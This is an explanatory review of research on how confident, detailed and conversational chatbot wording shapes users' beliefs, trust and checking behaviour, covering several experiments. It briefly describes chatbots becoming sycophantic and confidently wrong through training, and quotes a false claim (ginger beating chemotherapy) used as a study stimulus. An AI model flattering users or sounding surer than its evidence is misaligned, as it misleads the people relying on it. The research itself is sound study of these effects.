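# How confident and tailored chatbot answers affect belief, trust and continued use

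## What confident and adapted text means, and how its effects are measured

A chatbot is a program that answers typed questions in ordinary prose. Current ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to produce likely continuations. People use them mainly to find things out. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, cite a count of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users, most of whose messages ask for information or practical guidance. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction have tested whether how a chatbot presents its answers, apart from their content, changes what people believe, how much they trust the chatbot, what they decide and whether they use it again.

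Suppose a user asks why a phone battery runs down so quickly on winter walks. A chatbot could give the same explanation in at least four ways.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Hedged | The cold might be the cause. Low temperatures possibly slow the chemical reactions in the battery, so it may deliver less power until it warms up. |
| Plainly asserted | The cold is the cause. Low temperatures slow the chemical reactions in the battery, so it delivers less power until it warms up. |
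| Simplified for a beginner | The cold is the cause. Tiny particles have to move through the battery to make electricity. In the cold they move slowly, so you get less power until the phone warms up. |
| Warm, and framed around the user's job | Great question! 😊 The cold is the cause. You're a baker, so think of dough in a chilly kitchen: the yeast is all there, but it works slowly. A cold battery also delivers less power until it warms up. |

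Confident wording presents a claim as settled. A plain "is" is enough to do this, and words such as "undoubtedly" add emphasis. Hedging signals doubt with phrases such as "might", "possibly" or "I'm not sure". It affects meaning as well as style, because a reader who takes "might" at face value learns that the claim is less than certain. If an ageing battery and another cause could explain a fault equally well, a hedged diagnosis is better than a confident one. The standard for judging such wording is calibration, the match between how confident a statement sounds and how often such statements turn out right. Readers are also called calibrated when their trust in a source matches its record of accuracy.

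The simplified and the warm answers are examples of tone adaptation, which covers any change in how an answer is presented to suit the user. Complexity matching fits an explanation to the user's level of knowledge. Contextualization frames it in terms of the user's job, studies or interests, as the dough does for the baker. Warmth consists of friendly cues such as greetings, praise and emojis. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, built assistants that differed only in contextualization and warmth and gave every participant the same arguments. The contextualized answers were still about 21 words longer, which shows how hard it is to change only one feature of a text. Personalization is a broader term that also includes addressing people by name and, in much political research, choosing different arguments for people with different opinions, which changes the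 content as well as the framing.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user beyond what the facts support. "Great question" leans toward this. A clearer case would be if the baker had wrongly insisted that the manufacturer drains batteries every winter to sell new phones, and the chatbot had agreed. Information density is the number of fact-checkable claims in a message or conversation. It can rise or fall while the tone stays the same.

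### Belief, trust, reliance and engagement

Persuasion is a change in belief or attitude that a message causes, whether or not the message is true. Experimenters usually measure it by asking participants to rate their belief or attitude before and after the exchange. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), for instance, records how much a participant's certainty about a claim changes, and counts a change towards the chatbot's stance as positive.

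Trust is the user's attitude that the chatbot is competent or well-meaning, and researchers mostly measure it with agreement scales. Reliance is the act of following the chatbot's advice in a decision. Yazan and colleagues measured belief and reliance separately by asking participants, after the conversation, how confident they were in a panel of experts (from 0 to 100) and whether to approve the budget those experts had recommended. Engagement is how much people use a chatbot, which can be high even when they believe little of what it says, for example if they use it for company. Researchers measure engagement by the length of conversations, by choices between chatbots or by return over time.

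Trust and reliance can also change independently. For example, a traveller may trust a chatbot less because it sent her to the wrong platform last month, and she would now give it a poor rating. But at an unstaffed station at midnight, with no timetable and no one to ask, she still relies on it and goes to the platform it names.

A rating of trust is poor evidence about people's decisions, as the first experiment of Jones and colleagues also shows. One group of students discussed four reasoning questions with an AI adviser that always argued for the wrong answer, and they saw the correct answer after each conversation. At the end, they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among students whose adviser had always been right. But on a fifth question, their adviser had still persuaded 61% of them to accept its answer.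 One reason may be that people don't notice what sways them. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) suggest this explanation in *Cheap talk and credibility*, where ratings of a human adviser's credibility only loosely matched the adviser's actual influence, with correlations of .44 and .20 in their two studies (1 would be a perfect match).

### What older theories predict about a chatbot

Much of the thinking behind these experiments predates chatbots by decades, and the oldest strand is research on source credibility. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students identical articles on four topics and varied only the name at the end. An article on atomic submarines carried the name of either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which only 1% rated trustworthy.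 Across all topics, the share of cases in which opinion moved towards the article, minus the share in which it moved away, was 23.0% under trusted names and 6.6% under distrusted ones. The students learned about as many facts either way, so distrust seems to have reduced acceptance but not learning. On the future of cinemas, however, the less trusted source, a gossip columnist, was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. Over the following month the students' scepticism faded as they came to separate the content from its source, which psychologists call the sleeper effect.

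For chatbots, the theory implies that the same paragraph will persuade readers more if they regard the system as expert and impartial. The sleeper effect suggests that a warning about unreliability may lose its influence while readers still remember the claim.

The elaboration likelihood model, developed by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo in the 1980s, describes two routes by which a message can change attitudes, depending on how much thought the reader gives it. On the central route, a reader who is motivated and able to think about the message weighs its arguments. Attitudes that change this way tend to last and to predict behaviour, according to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*. On the peripheral route, an unmotivated or distracted reader relies on surface cues, and any change is more temporary. Checkable detail in a chatbot's answer should therefore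 matter most to attentive readers, and an assured or friendly tone to inattentive ones. Yazan and colleagues point out that contextualization could work by either route, because a familiar frame may serve as a cue that the source is trustworthy, or may make the topic feel relevant and so prompt closer reading. Closer reading should make good arguments more persuasive and bad ones less so, so the model does not predict that framing an answer around someone's job will always make it more persuasive.

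The confidence heuristic is the often sensible habit of taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) traces it to a theoretical proposal by Thomas and McFadyen, who showed mathematically that it lets two people pool what they know efficiently, provided they want the same outcome and each sounds about as sure as their evidence warrants. A used-car dealer's confidence persuades few buyers because his interests plainly differ from theirs. In an experiment by Pulford and colleagues, the heuristic worked about as well over instant messaging as face to face, which suggests that words alone can convey confidence and that a chatbot needs no voice or face to trigger the heuristic.

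Assurance can win people over even when it carries no information about accuracy. Wake Forest University (2001) reported experiments with two stock advisers who had been right equally often; two thirds of participants preferred to hire the overconfident one. The rival view, the calibration hypothesis, holds that overconfidence backfires once people find out about it. Sah and colleagues tested the two against each other by asking participants to estimate strangers' weights from photographs with an adviser's help. They scored influence as the distance a person moved divided by the distance to the advice:

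influence = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Someone who first guessed 150 pounds, heard 170 and settled on 165 would score 0.75, having moved three-quarters of the way toward the advice. In their second study, participants who never learned how accurate the adviser was averaged 0.93 with confident advisers and 0.60 with unconfident ones, whether or not the advice was right. When participants received free feedback, their use of the advice depended on its accuracy, and confident advisers who were wrong got the lowest credibility ratings of all. Confidence also discouraged checking in a third group, whose members had to give up a lottery ticket to get feedback. Of those with an unconfident adviser, 53% did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one.

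Confident wording from a chatbot should therefore have the most effect when users cannot or do not bother to check the answer. But not everyone will respond the same way. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers regarded moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself was fairly certain.

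Communication accommodation theory, developed by the social psychologist Howard Giles and many collaborators over some fifty years, deals with how people adjust their speech to one another. Moving towards the other person's way of speaking is called convergence, and moving away from it is called divergence. People usually respond well to convergence. *Communication, context, and consequence*, by Giles, Coupland and Coupland, reviews a study in which listeners were more willing to grant a man's request for help when he spoke at their own speed. It also describes nurses who used baby talk with care home residents regardless of their abilities. Capable residents found it demeaning, while some of the frailer ones found it comforting.

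In communication accommodation theory, overaccommodation means adjusting too much and underaccommodation means adjusting too little. Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, extend both terms to machines and cite a study in which people judged social robots that overaccommodated more favourably than robots that underaccommodated. A chatbot that judges a user's level correctly should therefore be better liked and easier to understand, while one that guesses too low may sound condescending. These predictions mostly concern rapport and comprehension, and an answer could achieve both without changing the user's beliefs.

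### Why an assured answer need not be a correct one

The heuristic requires that assurance follow knowledge, but training can produce a language model that sounds sure when it is wrong. In the first stage, developers adjust the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This rewards plausible continuations, and a false sentence in the style of an encyclopaedia can be very plausible. In a later stage, people score sample answers and the developers adjust the model towards the kinds that score well. Raters tend to prefer answers that fit what they already think, so this stage can produce sycophancy as a by-product. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) conclude that chatbots' answers are often fluent and confident regardless of accuracy. They add that when a chatbot does express more or less certainty, this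 may be due more to consistency with its earlier text, or to a user's objection, than to the evidence.

Many confident answers are right, but their tone gives readers little help in identifying the wrong ones. The condition of shared interests is also doubtful, because companies that run chatbots face commercial pressure to keep people using them.

### Persuasion by reasons and manipulation

If tone can persuade people without informing them, it matters how an answer persuades. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish two kinds of persuasive output. Rationally persuasive text offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative text exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to impair the reader's decision-making. Both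 definitions refer to what the text is likely to do, so researchers can apply them without deciding whether a language model has intentions.

The battery answer gives a reason that the user can check by warming the phone and seeing whether the power returns. Adding the word "undoubtedly" would give the user nothing more to check. But El-Sayed and colleagues concede that reasoning and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, citing a fitness coach who presents good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. An invented statistic is even harder for a reader to classify. It counts as manipulation because it misrepresents the facts, yet it looks like evidence, and a careful reader may give it more weight than a careless one would. Honest reasons can also lead to a bad result, as when someone follows sound advice about a nutritious meal without knowing that the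 child they are feeding has an allergy. Distinguishing reasoning from manipulation therefore cannot by itself establish whether adaptation makes harmful content more dangerous, which is a question about outcomes.

### How experiments isolate an effect

People who choose a warm chatbot may differ from those who choose a terse one, for example by being lonelier or more trusting to begin with. Random assignment avoids this problem because chance decides who gets which version. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, so a later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned 407 people to four assistants: neutral, warm, contextualized, and both warm and contextualized. This design can also show whether the two features interact, meaning that their combined effect differs from the sum of their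 separate effects. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how warm and how personalized the assistant had seemed, to check that they had noticed the differences.

A control group gets no treatment, or a version without the feature under study. Yazan and colleagues give an example of how adding one can change the findings. In three political experiments by Lin and colleagues, every participant received personalized answers, and a later analysis identified personalization as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group without personalization and found no significant difference.

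When a question has two possible answers, an unsure person may switch by chance, so the share of people who switch after advice should sometimes be compared with the share expected to switch by chance. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability of a chance switch as (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's earlier confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, so that someone certain never switches and someone wholly unsure switches half the time. On their final question, this estimate averaged 40%, so the 61% who followed the unreliable adviser should be compared with 40%, not zero.

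Researchers usually report effects in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If 40% of one group and 50% of another accept a claim, the effect is 10 points, although acceptance is 25% higher in relative terms. When beliefs are rated from 0 to 100, a 10-point effect is an average, so everyone may have moved a little or a few people may have moved a lot. Studies also use different scales. Jones and colleagues' original scale spanned 200 points, from full confidence in one answer to full confidence in its opposite, so they halved the changes to make them comparable with other studies.

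A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would seldom produce one so large. Finding no significant difference does not rule out an effect, because a small study can easily miss a small one. Yazan and colleagues calculated that their sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting a change in persuasion of about a fifth of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of change in warmth or contextualization. They could well have missed smaller effects.

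## How confident wording and supporting detail change readers' beliefs

Chatbot answers are often both confident and detailed, so it is hard to tell from everyday use which of the two persuades people. Zekun Wu of Saarland University and four colleagues varied them separately in the experiment reported in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. The final sample was 304 adults in the United States, who each judged 24 statements, half of them factual claims to check and half debatable opinions from Reddit. Participants rated each statement on a slider from 0 (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100 (certainly true, or complete agreement), read one AI-written answer and then rated the statement again. The slider could not be set to 50, so everyone had to take a side. On factual claims the answer was always correct, though participants were not told this. On opinions it supported the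 participant's view half the time.

Each answer had one of two levels of detail and one of three levels of confidence. A low-detail answer cited one source and gave one key fact, with at most one statistic, while a high-detail answer had at least two of each. The medium-confidence wording was the language model's default prose, which contained neither hedges nor emphatic markers. The researchers then had the model rewrite each answer with phrases such as "I'm not sure" for low confidence or "undoubtedly" for high confidence, without changing the content.

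The "medium" confidence answers were plain assertions, along the lines of "The Games took place in Rio de Janeiro", so they count as confident wording, as do the high-confidence answers. The experiment therefore compares hedging with two kinds of confident wording, plain and emphatic.

### Belief switch and belief shift

Earlier studies mostly recorded whether a user accepted the AI's suggestion, which misses people who keep their opinion but hold it less firmly. Wu's team used two measures to capture both kinds of change. They subtracted 50 from every rating, so that beliefs ran from −50 to +50 and the sign showed which side a person was on. Let x₁ be the belief before the answer and x₂ the belief after it, and let a be +1 if the answer supports the statement and −1 if it opposes it. Then:

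belief switch = 1 if x₁ × x₂ < 0, otherwise 0

belief shift = a × (x₂ − x₁)

Suppose a participant first rates a claim at 30 out of 100, which becomes −20 after subtracting 50. The answer supports the claim, and she moves to 65, or +15. Her shift is 15 − (−20) = 35, and she has also switched because the sign changed. If she had moved only to 45 (−5), her shift would have been 15, with no switch. A shift is negative when someone moves away from the side the answer takes. A switch counts in either direction, so it also includes the odd case of someone who first agreed with the answer and then changed sides.

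### Plain assertion moved beliefs furthest

| Wording | Label in the experiment | Mean shift toward the answer's side | Influence participants reported (0–100) | Judgments that moved away from the answer's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | Low confidence | 10.6 | 56.7 | 22.7% |
| Plainly asserted | Medium confidence | 15.6 | 63.1 | 17.6% |
| Emphatic | High confidence | 13.2 | 61.9 | 17.5% |

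Plain assertion and emphatic wording both moved beliefs significantly further than hedging did, but only plain assertion made people significantly more likely to switch sides. It roughly doubled the odds of switching, so someone with a 20% chance after a hedged answer would have about a 35% chance after a plain one. The researchers had predicted that more confident wording would have more influence, but the results for emphatic wording did not support this.

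There is only thin evidence that emphatic words such as "undoubtedly" persuade readers less than plain assertion does. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* compares each kind of wording with hedging but reports no test of one against the other. In its regression, plain assertion added 5.8 points to the shift in belief and emphatic wording added 3.4, each with a standard error of about 1.2. The gap is about two standard errors, which is borderline, but it fits Palmeira and Heath's finding that reflective people see moderately confident advisers as more expert than very confident ones. At the least, emphatic wording seems to have been no more persuasive than plain assertion.

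The last column of the table gives the share of judgments in which people moved away from the answer's side, calculated from the counts in the paper. (The paper's text also gives a rate of 45.1% for emphatic answers, which is inconsistent with those counts.) Some of these people had misread the answer. Across all judgments, participants misidentified which side the answer took in almost 10% of cases, and they moved away from its side in 75% of those cases, compared with 13% of the others. But misreadings were about equally common under all three wordings, so they can't explain why more people moved away from hedged answers. Perhaps some readers took a half-hearted argument for a claim as a sign that no better one existed.

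### The effect of detail

Detailed answers were also more persuasive. In the regression, high detail added 3.7 points to the shift and multiplied the odds of a switch by about 2.4. The paper gives an average shift of 11.6 for both levels of detail, which cannot be right because the overall mean was about 13. If 11.6 is the average for sparse answers, the average for detailed answers must be about 14.7.

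Adding facts changed people's beliefs about as much as removing hedges did, and the researchers found no significant interaction between the two. But the two effects should be judged differently. Someone who is more convinced by three relevant facts than by one may be reasoning well, as may someone who discounts an answer that begins "I'm not sure". The plain and emphatic versions, however, contained the same evidence, and their wording was unrelated to accuracy in this experiment.

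Beliefs also shifted more for factual claims (15.4 points on average) than for opinions (10.9). People who began near the middle of the scale moved much further than people with firm views, and the wording also made more difference to them. After reading a correct, sourced answer to a factual question, participants were still on the wrong side of the scale 20% of the time, down from about 37% before.

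### Limits of the experiment

The factual answers were always correct, so any hedging in them was unwarranted, and people who followed the confident versions became better informed. The experiment therefore shows that confident wording is persuasive, but not how often it would mislead people. It may also overstate how receptive people are, since about 85% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree and 94% reported moderate or higher trust in AI. The researchers also excluded ten people who scored below 50% on the factual claims. This is a normal precaution against careless answers, but because the AI was always right on these claims, a low score also meant frequent disagreement with it.

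Participants read one prepared answer per statement and could not ask follow-up questions. Nobody checked whether their new beliefs lasted until the next day. The statements were trivia, so the stakes were much lower than for medical questions, for example, where tone may matter more or less.

### Longer explanations look more accurate

Wu's detailed answers had a higher information density, but they were presumably also longer, so some readers may have responded to the length. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied length directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their participants read a model's answer to a question and estimated the probability that it was correct. The older models GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

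A language model's calculations yield a probability for each possible answer, which ordinary users never see. Steyvers and colleagues used it as the model's own confidence and compared it with the participants' estimates in two ways. The first measure, expected calibration error, sorts the estimates into bands and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of estimates in the band) × |average confidence − actual accuracy|

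For example, people might rate 60 out of 100 answers as 90% likely to be correct on average, when only 60% of those are correct. They rate the other 40 at 60%, and half of those are correct. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.22, and a perfectly calibrated reader would score zero. The second measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

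Participants did much worse than the models' internal probabilities on both measures. The probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 at separating right answers from wrong ones, while people who read the models' normal explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The explanations thus conveyed very little of the models' internal information about reliability. People also tended to overestimate how often the answers were right.

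Part of that overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers purposely included many on which the models were unsure, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were correct. Participants who assumed the chatbot was as reliable as usual would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions. The choice of questions does not explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because that measure depends only on how they ranked the answers.

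In a second set of experiments, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. The median was 64 to 115 words for the longest, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for the short ones. The briefest gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words. Participants' estimates rose with each step up in stated confidence. This does not conflict with Wu's results, because "somewhat sure" is a mild hedge and Wu's medium answers had no hedge.

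Estimates also rose with each increase in length, but the extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare answers, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference. Steyvers and colleagues infer that participants processed the explanations shallowly and treated length as a sign of quality, much as the peripheral route of the elaboration likelihood model would predict.

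They also suggest why a model that is internally unsure may still write a convincing explanation. Once it has produced an answer, it generates text that fits that answer, so the result reads like a one-sided argument. Training adds to this, because the people who rate sample answers tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones. Wu's detailed answers contained sources and statistics, so some of their effect may well have come from that evidence, though neither experiment can show how much.

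### Confident reasoning that contains errors

Chatbots increasingly show the steps behind their conclusions, which in principle gives users a chance to catch mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a confident tone makes those mistakes harder to catch. Each of their 800 participants saw one case, which consisted of a picture and short description of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or had one planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers also randomly assigned each case a hedged, neutral or confident tone. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and confident ones used "definitely" or "without doubt". Neutral versions could include words such as "likely" and "suggests",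 so they were a little more tentative than Wu's plain assertions.

Participants were asked whether the reasoning contained an error, and 50.4% said yes when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Tone had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system, so a survey that measured only trust would have missed the effect. This is consistent with earlier studies, in which people's ratings were only loosely linked to their behaviour.

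The three percentages seem to combine sound and flawed reasoning, because participants reported an error in about 58% of the flawed cases alone. Some of the drop could therefore reflect fewer false alarms rather than more missed errors. But tone had its largest effect on missing steps, which are real flaws. These were also the hardest to notice. Only 39% of participants reported an error when a step was missing, compared with 69% for contradictions and 66% for invented details. To notice a missing step, readers have to work out what should be there, while a contradiction is visible in the text. A confident tone may discourage that effort.

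Participants who missed a flaw in the reasoning agreed with the verdict almost as much as those who read sound reasoning (4.08 and 4.21 on a seven-point scale), while those who noticed a flaw agreed less (3.30). Noticing the flaw may not fully explain the lower agreement, because people who already disagree with a verdict have more reason to look for mistakes. Park and colleagues found signs of this among participants who read sound reasoning. When the verdict differed from the accepted answer, 27% reported an error, compared with only 4% when it matched.

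Moral judgments about pictures are an unusual test, and each participant saw only one. Asking people about errors also makes them more alert than most users. If a confident tone lowers error reports even when people are this alert, it could plausibly do so in ordinary reading. However, nobody in this experiment had to act on the advice.

### Confidence that users read into a machine

Wording is only one thing that can make a person or machine seem confident. Colombatto and Fleming (2026) removed wording entirely in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*. In most of their seven experiments, participants watched another person or a machine make choices and rated how confident it seemed in each one, from 0 to 100. In the first, the task was to pick which of two noisy images contained a faint striped patch. Participants rated faster choices as more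 confident. They also rated correct choices as more confident, particularly when the patch was easy to see.

The same choices also looked more confident when they came from a machine. The researchers generated the robot's and the person's behaviour in the same way, but participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. A similar gap appeared when the only difference was the label "computer algorithm", with no picture of a robot. The gap shrank to about four points when the task was to say which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and there was no significant difference overall when it was to recognize emotions in faces.

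That pattern suggests that people think machines are confident at tasks they expect machines to do well. Colombatto and Fleming tested this in their last experiment by first showing participants two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The two then performed equally well, but participants rated the one that had been more accurate almost four points more confident. In another experiment, where participants could revise their own choice after seeing advice, they deferred to an algorithm more often than to a person.

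The participants in this research read no chatbot prose, so the results bear on chatbots only indirectly, although HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* presented the research as being about "smooth-talking AI". A user who believes a system is accurate may hear confidence in a plain sentence that would seem neutral from a stranger, which might help explain why Wu's unmarked answers did not need a word like "undoubtedly". The gap between machine and human narrowed as participants watched more choices, so experience can partly correct the impression.

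Speed may also work differently in conversation. According to NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, brief delays made chatbot replies seem more thoughtful and useful. The two findings are compatible, because an adviser who answers instantly can seem very sure but not very thoughtful. However, they suggest that faster replies may not always win more trust.

### Hedging and reliance

If confident wording persuades people whether or not it is justified, chatbots could counter this by saying when they are unsure. In early experiments from 2024, reviewed in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance on wrong answers. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found that similar phrases made users more likely to check the information themselves.

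*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence scores, a more explicit signal than wording, by varying the scores attached to an AI's recommendations. High scores led people to accept wrong recommendations, and low, poorly calibrated scores led them to reject correct ones. Participants also found the system more useful when it displayed high confidence, so a company that wants satisfied users has some reason to avoid hedging. But well-calibrated scores also made the system seem more useful, so honesty about uncertainty need not drive users away.

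Hedges help when they appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Hedging every answer would only replace overconfidence with underconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated how much selective hedging would help by keeping only the ratings from their second set of experiments where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, for example "I am not sure" where the probability was low. In these ratings, people's estimates were closer to the true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The comparison is a simulation, since no participant used a chatbot that consistently hedged this way. Someone who did might learn over time to take its hedges more seriously.

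Park and colleagues sampled step-by-step answers from six current models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They found hedges in 24% to 48% of the answers and markers of certainty in roughly 35% to 50%. Two of their three prompts asked for an explicit statement of certainty, so everyday answers may contain fewer of both. The counts also don't show whether the hedges were in the weaker answers.

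In multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, matching the model's wording to its confidence helped participants judge when to trust it. It did not make their own answers more accurate, because most of them knew too little about the subject to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Hedged wording is more useful to people who can look the answer up. After reading the model's answer, participants kept it 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of the same cases.

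## False health advice from a conversational chatbot

*Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026) reports an experiment on whether a chatbot's conversational manner makes people trust false health advice, and whether a fact-checking tool protects them. Liao and Sundar told 477 American adults, aged 18 to 77, that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant called Aida. Aida actually followed the same script for everyone, according to a Russian newspaper report on the study, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026).

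One version of Aida greeted participants, made small talk, referred back to details from earlier in the chat and displayed its answers letter by letter, as if typing. The less conversational version did none of this. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that each participant sent Aida one question from a list of samples, and that the chatbot gave false information during the exchange, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Liao called some of the false claims ridiculous. The claims stayed on the screen for about eight seconds.

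People who used the conversational Aida trusted it more than people who used the plainer version, and they were more likely to find the false information credible. These findings are based on ratings, and nobody in the experiment had to make a decision about their health. A higher rating doesn't necessarily mean that someone believes the claim. Someone who moves from "certainly false" to "probably false" finds the ginger claim more credible but would presumably still choose chemotherapy.

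The experiment also can't show which feature of the conversational version mattered. The greetings and small talk add warmth, and the references to earlier details are a simple way of adapting to the user. The typing effect, which does neither, may have worked by slowing the answer down, since brief delays can make a chatbot's replies seem more thoughtful. None of these features involves firmer wording, so the result is separate from the effect of confident wording in Wu's experiment.

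### The negative machine heuristic

Liao and Sundar explain the result with a mental shortcut they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines, unlike people, are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgments or detect emotions. Someone who assumes this has a reason to discount a machine's health advice, because good advice often depends on judgment and on understanding the patient. In their account, a chatbot that chats and remembers seems less like a machine, which weakens the assumption and the distrust that follows from it.

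The conversational style apparently did not strengthen the positive machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are more objective and accurate than people. Век reports that participants found the conversational Aida less cold and robotic than the plain one, but no more accurate or objective. This fits Colombatto and Fleming's finding that people thought a machine was more confident than a person when judging images, but not when recognizing emotions in faces. People seem to see human understanding as machines' weak point, and a conversational manner appears to supply it.

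Trusting a chatbot more because it remembers personal details is sensible for some questions. A chatbot that remembers a user's bad knee may give her better exercise advice than one that doesn't. But ginger's effect on tumours doesn't depend on what the chatbot remembers about her, so its memory is not evidence for its claim about ginger.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The researchers controlled which Aida each person met, but not how mechanical it seemed to them. People who like technology may find a chatbot less mechanical and also trust it more, even if neither reaction causes the other. In an earlier conference abstract on the same experiment, Liao and Sundar instead attributed the higher trust to the social presence heuristic, in which a sense of dealing with another social being leads people to trust what it tells them. The two explanations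 may describe much the same impression, since something that seems more like a person usually seems less like a machine. Choosing between them would require an experiment that changed one impression without changing the other.

### What the fact-checking tool did

Liao and Sundar combined each version of Aida with one of four arrangements for checking its claims:

| Arrangement | What participants could do |
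|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Cue only | See a sign that the information might need checking, without being able to check it |
| Required check | Continue only after clicking a button to check the information |
| Optional check | Click the button or skip it |

McVerry describes the cue as a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, while Век describes it as a button that did nothing. The tool was modelled on ordinary fact-checking and let people see whether evidence supported Aida's answer.

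The cue alone made almost no difference to trust. People who checked the information found it much less credible, and this lower credibility was associated with lower trust in Aida. In the conference abstract, Liao and Sundar report that checking also weakened the positive machine heuristic. Checking and conversation may therefore act on different beliefs, with a friendly manner removing a reason to distrust the chatbot and a failed check removing a reason to trust it.

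Of the 122 people offered the optional check, 61 used it. Those 61 may already have been more doubtful, so the required check gives better evidence of the tool's effect.

A checking rate of one half is probably higher than in everyday use, where people have to find a source themselves. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 had cross-checked what they read, while 30 had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites, so these users seem to have been fairly cautious about acting on a chatbot's advice, though few checked it. But some of the people who skipped Aida's button may not have needed it, since a reader who already knows that ginger does not cure cancer has little to gain from looking it up.

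Optional tools may also miss the people who would benefit most. In a separate study of people who had both a chatbot and web search, Yazan (2026) found that the decision to verify depended mainly on how much a person already trusted chatbots. Some users checked whatever they read, and others trusted the chatbot by default. A warm style increased agreement with the chatbot when it was wrong. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that sceptical people were more likely to verify AI-written search answers. Cues inviting people to check did not make checking more common, and the researchers suspect that such cues may even reduce scrutiny. The answer's content influenced the decision to verify in Knor's experiment, but its properties mattered little in Yazan's.

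If optional checks mostly attract sceptics, a required check is the more promising design. However, requiring one for every answer would be tiresome, and people may learn to click through it without reading. Liao and Sundar also showed participants only false claims, so we can't tell from their experiment whether people who check a correct answer come to trust it more, as they should, or whether a required check makes people suspicious of any answer.

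### Was the tentative wording tentative enough?

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot, three for each of five problems: chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. The researchers, rather than a clinician, decided that ten of the answers were right and five were wrong. Eight of the 15 were labelled confident and seven tentative. For each answer, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with statements such as "I think the chatbot sounds confident in what it says" and "I would follow the advice".

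Denecke and Gabarron conclude that tone had little influence, because people tended to rate the chatbot as confident regardless of the wording. Averages calculated from their published ratings show what mattered more:

| Advice | Wording | Number of answers | Sounds confident | Would follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Confident | 5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Right | Tentative | 5 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Wrong | Confident | 3 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
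| Wrong | Tentative | 2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Participants rated right answers as sounding more confident than wrong ones by well over a point, while the labels "confident" and "tentative" made almost no difference to these ratings. This may be because participants who thought an answer was wrong were reluctant to say anything favourable about it, including that it sounded confident.

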